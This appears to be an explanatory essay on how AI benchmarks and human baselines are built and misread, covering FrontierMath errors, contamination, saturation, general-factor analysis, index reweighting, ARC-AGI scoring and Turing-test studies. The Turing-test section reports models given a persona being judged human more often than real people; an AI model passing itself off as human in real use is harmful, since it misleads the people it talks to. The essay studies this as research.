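The research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42 percent of the problems in the whole benchmark, whereas OpenAI's figure of 59.4 percent covers only the problems that models found hard. In the corrected version, the hardest tier has 43 problems, down from 50.

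### Questions the model has already seen

OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench Verified problems. This is hard for outsiders to detect because developers rarely publish their training data, but a model's output sometimes reveals it.

People see an ARC-AGI grid puzzle as coloured squares, but a language model receives rows of digits, and ARC Prize didn't explain in its instructions which digit stood for which colour. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours in its reasoning anyway. The most likely explanation is that its training data contained ARC puzzles or discussions of them.

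This is weaker evidence than a leaked answer would be. The public practice puzzles use the same colour code as the hidden test puzzles, so Gemini 3 could have learned the code without seeing any test puzzles. The colours alone also don't show how many points this familiarity added. Still, ARC-AGI depends on novelty, and the test is less novel to a model that recognises the puzzle format from a few rows of digits, even if each puzzle is new to it.

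Reusing old questions makes contamination more likely, and Bean and colleagues found that 42.6 percent of benchmarks took at least some items from earlier ones. The usual defence is to keep the questions or the answers secret. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, doubled the weight of private tests in its Intelligence Index from 20 to 40 percent in September 2026 to make it harder for developers to game. But when the questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for errors.

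### Room at the top

A good benchmark can become too easy for the best AI models within a year or so. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent on the corrected set in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues in which nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, the older ones more often.

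Saturation makes a benchmark useless for ranking the leading models long before it makes it useless for comparing them with people. If trained mathematicians averaged 60 percent on a test, five models that all scored 98 percent could not be ranked, but they would all still be well above the mathematicians on those questions. Saturation does hide how far a system exceeds the human baseline, and near the maximum score, mistakes in the answer key can account for most of the remaining errors.

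### Agreement with other tests

The last check compares a benchmark with other benchmarks. Two tests of reasoning should rank models in roughly the same order, and their rankings should agree less with those from a test of knowledge. Psychologists call these properties convergent validity and discriminant validity. If a reasoning test agrees with the knowledge test as well as it does with other reasoning tests, it's hard to say that it measures reasoning in particular.

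Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran this check on 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They labelled each benchmark by what its makers said it measured, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal (declining harmful requests). They then dropped four benchmarks on which the top model barely beat the median one, and four more on which the answer format had distorted the rankings. They calculated the Spearman correlation for every pair of the remaining 48, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models identically and −1 when they rank them in reverse order.

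Except for summarisation, capability benchmarks with different labels ranked models about as similarly as benchmarks with the same label. For example, a model's rank on a knowledge test predicted its rank on a reasoning test about as well as its rank on another reasoning test did.

Desai and colleagues checked this with the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks they fitted one statistical model that gave every AI system a single ability, and another that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. They then tried to predict answers they had held back. AUC, their measure of accuracy, is the chance that a statistical model rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. The gain from allowing two abilities is

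$$\Delta\mathrm{AUC} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{two abilities}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{one ability}}$$

and a value near zero means that one ability explains the answers as well as two.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain from two abilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

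By this measure, two reasoning benchmarks differ slightly more than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. The last row shows that the method can detect a real difference. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so models that score well on one kind of test tend to score badly on the other.

Desai and colleagues sorted reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free answers matched against a key, and free answers graded by another language model. A shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject. When they instead used only two groups, benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, a shared subject no longer helped predict agreement.

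Some benchmarks appear to measure the wrong thing. BBQ is a test of social bias that asks, for example, which of two people is strong when the passage says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases, so a company could report progress on bias when its model had only become better at reading carefully.

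Among the safety benchmarks, tests with the same label often disagreed. Desai and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the tests were badly built, since a word like "bias" might cover several unrelated things that each deserve their own test. The result for capabilities also calls for caution, because the open models they tested ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest models presumably beat the smallest at nearly everything, which would make any two capability tests agree. The pattern held both among models released before October 2024 and among later ones, but each group could still mix strong models with weak ones.

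### What a general factor does to a claim about one ability

When scores on many tests rise and fall together, statisticians can often summarise them with a single number per test-taker, the *general factor*. In the simplest version, the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + u_{ij}$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's general strength, $\lambda_j$ is how closely the benchmark follows general strength, and $u_{ij}$ is everything else, including any skill specific to the benchmark, the effect of its format, and luck.

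Suppose a company says that its model reasons better than any rival because it leads a reasoning benchmark for which $\lambda_j$ is 0.9. General strength then accounts for $0.9^2$, or 81 percent, of the variance in models' scores. The other 19 percent includes any ability specific to reasoning, along with the effects of format and luck. The company therefore has good evidence that its model is strong overall, but very little that it is especially good at reasoning. To show that, the company would need the model to score higher than its general strength predicts on several reasoning tests that are marked in different ways.

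General strength may also be less interesting than it sounds. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the dominant factor in scores from a large public leaderboard of open models was mostly a stand-in for model size. Zhu, who summarises that work, reports that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns adjusted for size. Developers of the leading models mostly don't publish model sizes, so Zhu used release dates instead. In a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. A leaderboard that compares models released many months apart largely sorts them by age. Newer models are better, but a buyer choosing between two models from the same month needs to know how those two differ.

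Zhu asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything beyond this general strength. The study used 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. One model at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance and tested the question in two ways.

Zhu first used factor analysis of the scores to test whether the economic benchmarks form a group of their own. The standard rule keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than factors in random data of the same shape do. The twelve benchmarks give twelve units of variation, and the first component explained 9.53 of them, or 79.4 percent. No second factor passed the rule, even after Zhu adjusted for release date, so on this test the economic benchmarks do not measure a separate ability.

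For the second test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Predictions from a plain average explained 77.1 percent of the variation, while predictions from three factors explained 80.8 percent, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance. The scores therefore contain some information that a single index leaves out.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. A small second dimension can improve a forecast and still be too small to pass the rule for keeping a factor, especially with only 96 configurations. The predictive result is also less robust, because the advantage reversed when Zhu used decision-tree methods, although those fitted the data worse. It also doesn't show that the economic benchmarks add anything the academic ones lack. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed in the data, and three factors also predicted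 the academic benchmarks better than one average did. Zhu didn't run the much better test of hiding all four economic benchmarks at once.

A general factor only describes how models differ from one another, so it doesn't support claims that they have general intelligence. If every model lacks an ability, their scores on it don't differ, and factor analysis can't reveal that it is missing. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for long-term memory storage under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Correlations also don't show how well models perform. Two benchmarks could rank fifty models in exactly the same order even if the best model scored 95 on one, far above the human baseline, and 30 on the other, far below the human baseline. To show that a system matches people at planning, evaluators still have to test planning.

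### An index rebuilt within days

If one number captures most of the differences between models, it is tempting to publish just that number. Artificial Analysis does this with its Intelligence Index, a weighted average

$$I = \sum_j w_j s_j$$

in which $s_j$ is a model's score on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight that the company gives it. What happened to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how much can depend on the weights.

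When Astra launched, the index put it about level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces Artificial Analysis's verdict of "similar performance" at a higher price. On 4 September Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.2 of the index, on which Astra scored four points higher than Sol but lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Version 4.3 followed within days, and on it Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place with 53 points, while Sol had 47.

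The table gives the weights in percent and Astra's results against Sol, which Artificial Analysis published on 9 September. Elo is a rating calculated by comparing the work of two models at a time.

| Component | Version 4.1 (June) | Version 4.2 (4 September) | Version 4.3 (days later) | Astra against Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2: tasks from 44 occupations | 20 | 10 | 10 | About 45 Elo lower |
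| AA-Briefcase: long office projects | 0 | 15 | 15 | About 90 Elo higher |
| Terminal-Bench: work through a command line | 16 | 10 | 10 (new, harder edition) | 19 points higher on the new edition |
| τ³-Banking: customer service | 14 | 5 | 0 | No figure |
| AutomationBench-AA: business workflows | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 points higher |
| GDP.pdf: long professional documents | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 points higher |
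| AA-Omniscience: accuracy | 8 | 10 | 10 | 4 points higher |
| AA-Omniscience: avoiding invented answers | 4 | 5 | 5 | 41 points higher |
| GPQA Diamond: science questions | 6 | 0 | 0 | No figure |
| Four other tests | 32 | 35 | 35 | No figure |

Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, which had the largest weight in the old index. Version 4.2 halved that weight and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and Astra beat Sol on both. Version 4.3 replaced two more tests. Astra leads by 19 points on the new Terminal-Bench, which has a weight of 10 percent and so adds 1.9 points to its lead on the index. Its lead on AutomationBench-AA adds a little under half a point. Together these two tests account for about 2.4 points of Astra's six-point lead over Sol, with only 15 percent of the weight.

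There is little sign that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index to suit a famous new model. It had been planning a new version for months and says it had held changes back to keep the index stable through several big launches. It removed GPQA Diamond because the test was saturated, as it had removed IFBench in June. Anthropic's models beat Astra on AA-Briefcase, the component with the largest weight in the new index.

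The right weights depend on what someone wants the model for, so neither the old weights nor the new ones are the correct ones. A firm that mostly needs help with the kinds of work in GDPval-AA would have reason to prefer Sol to Astra, wherever the index ranks them. Zhu's results suggest that re-weighting will seldom reorder models that are far apart, since a plain average predicts most of the variation in a benchmark it doesn't include. Re-weighting is much more likely to reorder models within a few points of each other, and the leading models are usually that close.

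Scores from different versions can't be compared. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 and 50 on version 4.3. Astra's 53 on version 4.3 is three points better than Fable 5's score on the same version, but it would look seven points worse next to Fable 5's older score. The change between versions depends on which tests a model is good at, so subtracting ten points from every old score wouldn't fix this. The open model MiMo-V2.5-Pro, for example, fell by 16 points, from 42 to 26.

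Scores can change even when the weights don't. In August, changes to the graders and one set of tasks moved most models' scores by less than a point but raised Muse Spark 1.2's by 2.7 points. By version 5.0, which the company's version history dates to October 2026, none of the tests in the June index remained in its original form. A chart connecting the published scores from June to October would show the leading models getting worse. Measuring the actual change would require rerunning the old models on the new tests.

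## Choosing the people the system is compared with

Artificial Analysis's index ranks AI systems against one another, so topping it doesn't show that a system has reached human-level ability. Showing that requires a human baseline, and whoever produces one has to decide whom to recruit, how many people to test, what to pay them, how much time and which tools to give them, and how to combine their results into one figure. Published human scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 range from about 53 to 100 percent, though all come from the same study of about 400 people.

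### The "superhuman" readers of 2023

By 2023, AI systems had beaten the human baselines on several well-known tests of reading and language, and many researchers called the systems superhuman. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced where the human scores came from. Much of their evidence concerns SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. On six of them, at least one of the five leading systems beat the human score.

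The systems answered every question, while on six of the tasks the human score came from a random sample of 100. For a task called BoolQ, that was 3 percent of the total. People scored 89 on BoolQ and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4. Random sampling avoids bias, but with only 100 questions the 95 percent range for a score of 89 is about six points either way, so the system's 3.4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

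Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others. On MultiRC, a reading task for which the pay is unknown, four people together scored 81.8 and the best system scored 89.6. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that poor pay made some people careless. That is plausible, but the tasks differed in difficulty as well as pay, so we can't tell from the scores how much pay mattered.

The makers of these tests also combined people's answers in different ways. For most tasks they took the majority answer of several people, but for WiC, a task about word meanings, they averaged the individual scores. A majority is usually more accurate than its members. If five people each have an 80 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

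$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k}\approx 0.94$$

A system that scored 88 would beat the average member of this group but lose to the group's combined vote. In practice, several people get the same ambiguous questions wrong, so voting helps less than the formula predicts.

Some of the official answers were wrong or debatable, which lowers people's scores more than systems' scores. A careful reader loses points when the answer key is wrong, but a system trained on similar questions can pick up patterns that happen to lead to the official answer. Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman ability, but that they couldn't claim people were still better either. Language models have improved enormously since then, but that doesn't make a poor human baseline more reliable.

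### Recruitment, time and tools

The choice of whom to recruit depends on the claim being tested. The representative sample of educated adults that Burnell and colleagues propose would suit a claim about people in general, but a claim about experts needs experts in the right subject. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, matched the questions to each human participant's field. About three quarters of the participants held doctorates. If chemists had answered the biology questions, the "expert" score would have understated how well biologists predict experiments.

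*AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities, recruited separate groups of high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers. They could use calculators and dictionaries, but not search engines or AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) paid 424 online fact-checkers £15 an hour and let them use the internet and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. The fact-checkers spent about three minutes on each question.

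Banning tools isolates what people know and can work out for themselves, while allowing them gives a better idea of what people achieve at work, where most use a search engine. But if the tools include AI, the "human" score partly measures AI, and a system that matches that score might still be better than any person working alone.

*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of judgment in designing experiments, tries to keep people from losing to AI systems just because people write code more slowly. It recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field beforehand. People and systems had the same time and computing budgets, and the same AI model wrote their code, but the people couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

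*TasteVal* had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as the baseline. This standard is demanding, but how demanding depends on the number of experts. If experts' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. A developer could therefore raise the baseline considerably by recruiting eight more experts of the same ability.

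Readers can easily miss such differences, because charts tend to show any of these figures as a line marked "human". *VISTA* (2026), which tests a harness for visual reasoning, uses a different human reference for each of three benchmarks: the performance of first-time players from the general public, the median score of players from a group of 106 people recruited online, and the mean accuracy of 16 adults with university degrees. Each reference is reasonable for its benchmark, but "above human" would mean something different on each.

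### The average person and the panel

ARC-AGI-2 consists of grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), 407 people tried candidate puzzles in 90-minute sessions, for a fee of $115 to $150 plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts each. This guaranteed that humans would "solve 100 percent" of the final benchmark, even if no single person could solve every puzzle.

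For ARC-AGI-1, the previous version, the comparable figure came from individuals. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that two people tried the private puzzles and scored 97 and 98 percent. The new version is harder, but its human score is 100 percent because a puzzle counts as solved when any two people solve it.

The effect of this rule is easy to calculate. If each of $n$ people has a chance $p$ of solving a puzzle, and they work independently, the chance that at least two succeed is

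$$P = 1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

With ten people who each solve 40 percent of puzzles, the chance $P$ that a puzzle passes is about 95 percent. Dropping the few puzzles that fail raises the panel's score to 100 percent, while the average person's score stays close to 40 percent. Some very hard puzzles also pass by luck. A puzzle that only one person in ten can solve has a 26 percent chance of passing.

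People also cite three lower figures for human performance on ARC-AGI-2. The forum analysis *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* quotes ARC Prize's statement that on average 75 percent of the people who attempted a question solved it, and suggests that easier training puzzles account for much of this figure. Epoch AI gives an average human score of 60 percent. The forum analysis estimates a human score of 53 percent or lower on the 120 puzzles that ARC Prize uses to score AI systems on its leaderboard. The table compares each figure with two AI scores that the discussion cites.

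| Human figure | What it counts | GPT-5.2 (52.9%) | Gemini Deep Think (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved | Far below | Below |
| 75% | People who solved a question, out of those who tried it | Below | Above |
| 60% | Average score of the people tested | Below | Above |
| About 53% or lower | Estimated average on the leaderboard puzzles | About level | Above |

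The lowest figure is the most relevant to a comparison with the average person, because it concerns the puzzles the AI systems had to solve. It is also the least certain, because the analysis divides an approximate number read from a chart, about 4.8 people who solved the typical leaderboard puzzle, by an average of nine or more who tried. If only eight had tried, the result would be 60 percent.

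Each of these averages probably understates what people could do with more patience. ARC Prize counted looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt. A commenter in the forum discussion points out that offering a bonus for each solution in a fixed session also rewarded people for abandoning hard puzzles. The average is therefore a poor measure of the limits of these people's ability, though it fairly reflects how they did in the session.

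People who cite the panel's score sometimes misdescribe the panel. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey of work on these benchmarks, attributes the 100 percent to "expert panels", but ARC Prize had recruited untrained members of the public. The difference matters because the error makes a system at 85 percent seem to be approaching expert skill, when it was already well ahead of the average person tested.

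The same gap appears in *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026), a set of 200 grid puzzles based on real-world objects and events such as melting ice. At least six people from a group of 80 undergraduates tried each puzzle. On average, 58 percent of their answers were correct, but 93.5 percent of the puzzles were each solved by at least two students. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 48 percent, even though it had up to twelve attempts at a puzzle and each student had one. It was 10 points behind the average student, or 45 points behind the group if a puzzle counts as solved when at least two students solve it.

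### Who played ARC-AGI-3

The environments in ARC-AGI-3 resemble small video games, each with several levels. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people from the general population, while the benchmark's technical paper gives the number as 486. Participants attended 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize told both the participants and the AI systems which actions were available, but not the rules or the goal. It didn't mention AI to the participants.

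In the tests reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each person could play an environment only once. They could restart the current level but not return to earlier ones. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. Participants received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each environment they solved. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort.

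About ten people tried each environment. ARC Prize kept an environment only if at least two of them finished every level, and it revised or dropped those that people found too hard. The claim that humans score 100 percent therefore means that at least two people solved each of the 135 environments in the final benchmark.

Individual players did much worse. ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public environments add up to 145 full solutions in 342 plays, or 42 percent. The average success rate per environment is slightly higher, at 45 percent, because 54 of the plays were in one environment that most people failed to finish. All 10 people who played the easiest environment finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished the hardest. ARC Prize deliberately made the public environments easier than the private ones it uses for official AI scores, so people's success rate on the private ones is probably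 lower.

Many of the people who failed completed most of the levels. In the environment that only 2 of 14 people finished, another four completed eight of the nine levels. Others gave up early. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 of the 20 minutes allowed. People tried about nine environments per session, so they had about ten minutes for each, and moving on from a difficult one was often the best way to earn more.

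### From actions to a score

AI systems don't get a score of 100 percent for finishing every level, because ARC-AGI-3 also scores how few actions they use. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the system's actions on each level, $a_l$, with a human baseline, $h_l$. The score for a completed level is

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

and an unfinished level scores zero. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Thinking and internal calculations don't count as actions. ARC Prize squares the ratio so that a system gets little credit for trying moves until something works.

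The technical paper is slightly inconsistent about the cap. Its text limits the level score to 115 percent, as the official method does, but its formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of up to 132 percent. A system that took 9 actions against a baseline of 10 would score 123 percent by the paper's formula and 115 percent by the official method.

Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the system completes the first $k$, the score is

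$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first fraction caps the score according to the levels completed. A system that finishes four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 67 percent, however efficiently it plays. The overall result is the average across games.

The same rules give a rough estimate of ordinary players' scores. Exactly ten people played each of five public environments, and the published table shows how far each person got. Applying the cap for completed levels gives an average score of at most 67 percent. The real average would be lower because wasted actions also reduce the score, and because these five environments had a higher success rate than the rest. A typical member of the public would therefore score well below the 100 percent that ARC Prize attributes to humans.

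### From the second-best player to the median

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the human baseline for each level was the second-best player's number of actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the baseline became the median player's number of actions and the cap on a level's score rose from 100 to 115 percent.

Suppose the second-best person finished a level in 10 actions and the median person in 14. A system that needed 20 actions would score $(10/20)^2$, or 25 percent, under the old rule and $(14/20)^2$, or 49 percent, under the new one.

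ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. First, in at least one level, a player had to make an early choice without knowing which option was better, and an unlucky choice made it impossible to finish in the fewest actions. With such a strict baseline, that bad luck could dominate the score. Second, under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on almost every level still lost points for a single slow one.

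The higher cap lets high scores on some levels make up for a low score on another. In a game with five levels, a system that scores 115 percent on the first four needs only 70 percent on the last to score 100 percent overall, so it can use about 20 percent more actions than the baseline on that level. Under the old cap, the same performance would have scored 90 percent overall.

ARC Prize estimated that the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for both people and AI. The effect on AI was bound to be small at the time, because an easier baseline doesn't help on a level that a system never finishes. The definition of "median" also limits the effect. ARC Prize counts only the people who completed the level, and if their number is even, it takes the slower of the middle two. When two or three people finished, the baseline is therefore still the second-best player. In 5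 of the 25 public environments, no more than three people completed the last level, which has the greatest weight, so its baseline didn't change.

In those environments, the median hardly represents a typical person. Where 2 of 14 people finished, the baseline for the last level comes only from those two. GPT-6 Astra later beat the median person on nearly all levels, but on the hardest ones the median covered only people who were skilled or persistent enough to finish.

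Critics had objected to the scoring from the start. The launch announcement contrasted 100 percent for humans with less than 1 percent for every leading AI system. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* cautioned that the two figures were on different scales. The human figure meant that people could finish every environment, while the AI figure was the square of the ratio between the system's efficiency and a strong player's. Some critics argued that a system playing as well as an average person would have scored far below 100 percent, and the results for the public environments support their argument.

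The critics' point does not fully account for the AI systems' low scores. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so any level it completes earns at least 4 percent. In the April version of the technical paper, the best system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent, so it completed at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight. A gentler formula would have raised its score but still left it far behind the people in the study.

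The order of the leading systems also changed between March and April, though their scores were so close to zero that the ranking meant very little. The Decoder had reported 0.37 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.25 percent for Opus 4.6, while the April paper gives them 0.4 and 0.5 percent. The new baseline might have contributed to this, but it can't be the only cause, because GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26 to 0.2 percent and changing the baseline from the second-best player to the median can never lower a score.

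ARC Prize presents its benchmark as a test of a general intelligence that ordinary people have, so the human median is a better comparison than the performance of strong players. A median that included the people who failed would be better still. ARC Prize's defenders argue for a strict human standard because nobody would have cared about a chess computer that could beat only average players. That is a good reason to compare systems with strong players when the claim is that AI surpasses people, but a poor one when the claim is about an ability that ordinary people have.

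### Lawyers and doctors

Professional exams often come with an existing comparison group, but it might not be the one readers imagine. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that this percentile appeared to be based on people who took the exam in February. Many of them had failed it the previous July, and as a group they score lower than July test takers.

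Martínez kept GPT-4's reported bar exam score but compared it with different groups of test takers. GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile of people taking the exam for the first time and about the 48th percentile of those who passed. On the essays alone, it was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. Someone who reads that a model is "in the top 10 percent on the bar exam" probably assumes it was compared with practising lawyers. Of these groups, the people who passed are the closest to practising lawyers, but the exam covers only part of what lawyers do.

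A comparison can also use the right profession but test its members in unfamiliar conditions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a doctor or an AI system asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft's system diagnosed 85.5 percent of the cases correctly in its most accurate setting. Twenty-one experienced doctors, who tried some of the same cases, averaged 20 percent.

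The doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI. Those restrictions make sense for measuring unaided human performance, which was Microsoft's aim, but the result doesn't show that the system is four times as good as doctors at their jobs. The doctors were generalists, and the journal picks unusually hard cases. In a clinic, a generalist faced with such a patient would look things up and probably refer the patient to a specialist. The study didn't measure how much of the 65-point gap would remain if the doctors could do the same.

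One way to find out would be to test the same people twice. *SciPredict* had its scientists answer the questions first unaided and then with background information on the task, and it put the models through the same two rounds. For doctors, a second round with reference works and a specialist to consult would separate what they know from what they can find out, and would give hospitals a comparison much closer to the choice they face.

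### Publishing the individual results

ARC Prize released the step-by-step record of each of the 342 plays, so outside researchers can calculate the average, median or best result. If the foundation had published only its claim that humans can solve every environment, nobody else could have calculated the 42 percent success rate. Tedeschi and colleagues had recommended publishing individual answers for this reason, along with how many people took part, who they were, what training they had and how much they earned.

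*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge, asks developers for similar details. They should state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how the human test differed from the AI test. A developer that summarises the human scores differently from the model's, for example by comparing the model's average with the best human result, has to justify the choice.

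Developers have not followed these practices consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the standard with reports on three leading models from spring 2025. All three developers included some of the recommended details about their tests, but they were inconsistent about many of them, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

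## Using people as judges of the system's work

The doctors, students and puzzle-solvers in those comparisons took the same test as the AI system. A translation, a business plan or a conversation has no answer key, so evaluators often ask people to judge the system's work instead. The evaluators choose the judges, what they see, how long they have and how the question is worded. One set of judges rated a translation system's work as equal to that of professional translators, while another set rated the same system's work as worse.

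### The Turing test with language models

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested modern models with the three-party version of Turing's game. A judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system simultaneously for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. According to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, 126 of the participants were undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, and 158 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Jones and Bergen randomly assigned them to be either judges or the humans the judges talked to.

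The researchers tried two sets of instructions on the models. The first told the model only that it was in a Turing test. The second gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used its slang.

| System | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without it | 38% |
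| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

The judge has to choose one of the two, so a system's score and the human's add up to 100 percent. Judges picked the real person over GPT-4.5 only 27 percent of the time when the model had its persona, but 64 percent when it didn't. The result therefore supports a claim about GPT-4.5 playing a character that researchers wrote for it. Bergen says the models can seem human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

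A score of 73 percent is also oddly high. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out that a machine shouldn't be able to outperform people at this game, because judges faced with a perfect imitation would have to guess, and the machine would win half the time. These judges noticed differences between the model and the people but drew the wrong conclusion from them, so reversing all their verdicts would have made them right 73 percent of the time. Most judges made small talk, and they tended to take typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person.

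Jones and Bergen conclude that models can pass as people in short chats, which matters for fraud and trust online, but they don't conclude that the models think as people do. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The lowest scores in the table support this, since ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o even though GPT-4o is far more capable.

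Critics reply that this version of the test is too easy to show much. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* cites a test with no time limit in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten cases. Ten cases are very few, and Jones and Bergen got a different result when they repeated their experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but the model changed along with the time limit. LLaMa was tested in both experiments, and tripling the time made no difference to its score. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to pick out real group discussions from simulated ones and succeeded 61 percent of the time. Length had no significant effect in that study either.

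Trained judges might do better. In an earlier experiment, Jones and Bergen (*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, 2023) found that people who knew more about language models, or had played the game more often, were better at identifying the models. This is only a correlation, and Dolan says tests with computer scientists and trained judges still need to be done. Until then, the claim that models pass the Turing test applies only to untrained judges.

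Whether a system passes a Turing test also depends on the pass mark. In a two-party version, each judge talked to a single partner and said whether it was human. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, report that judges called GPT-4 human 54 percent of the time and actual humans human 67 percent of the time. They count this as a pass, which it is if the pass mark is 50 percent, the rate expected from random guessing, but not if GPT-4 has to match the rate for humans.

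### Parity with human translators

Machine translation had a similar dispute several years earlier. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) claimed that Microsoft's system translated news as well as professional translators, and found that it clearly beat non-professionals recruited online.

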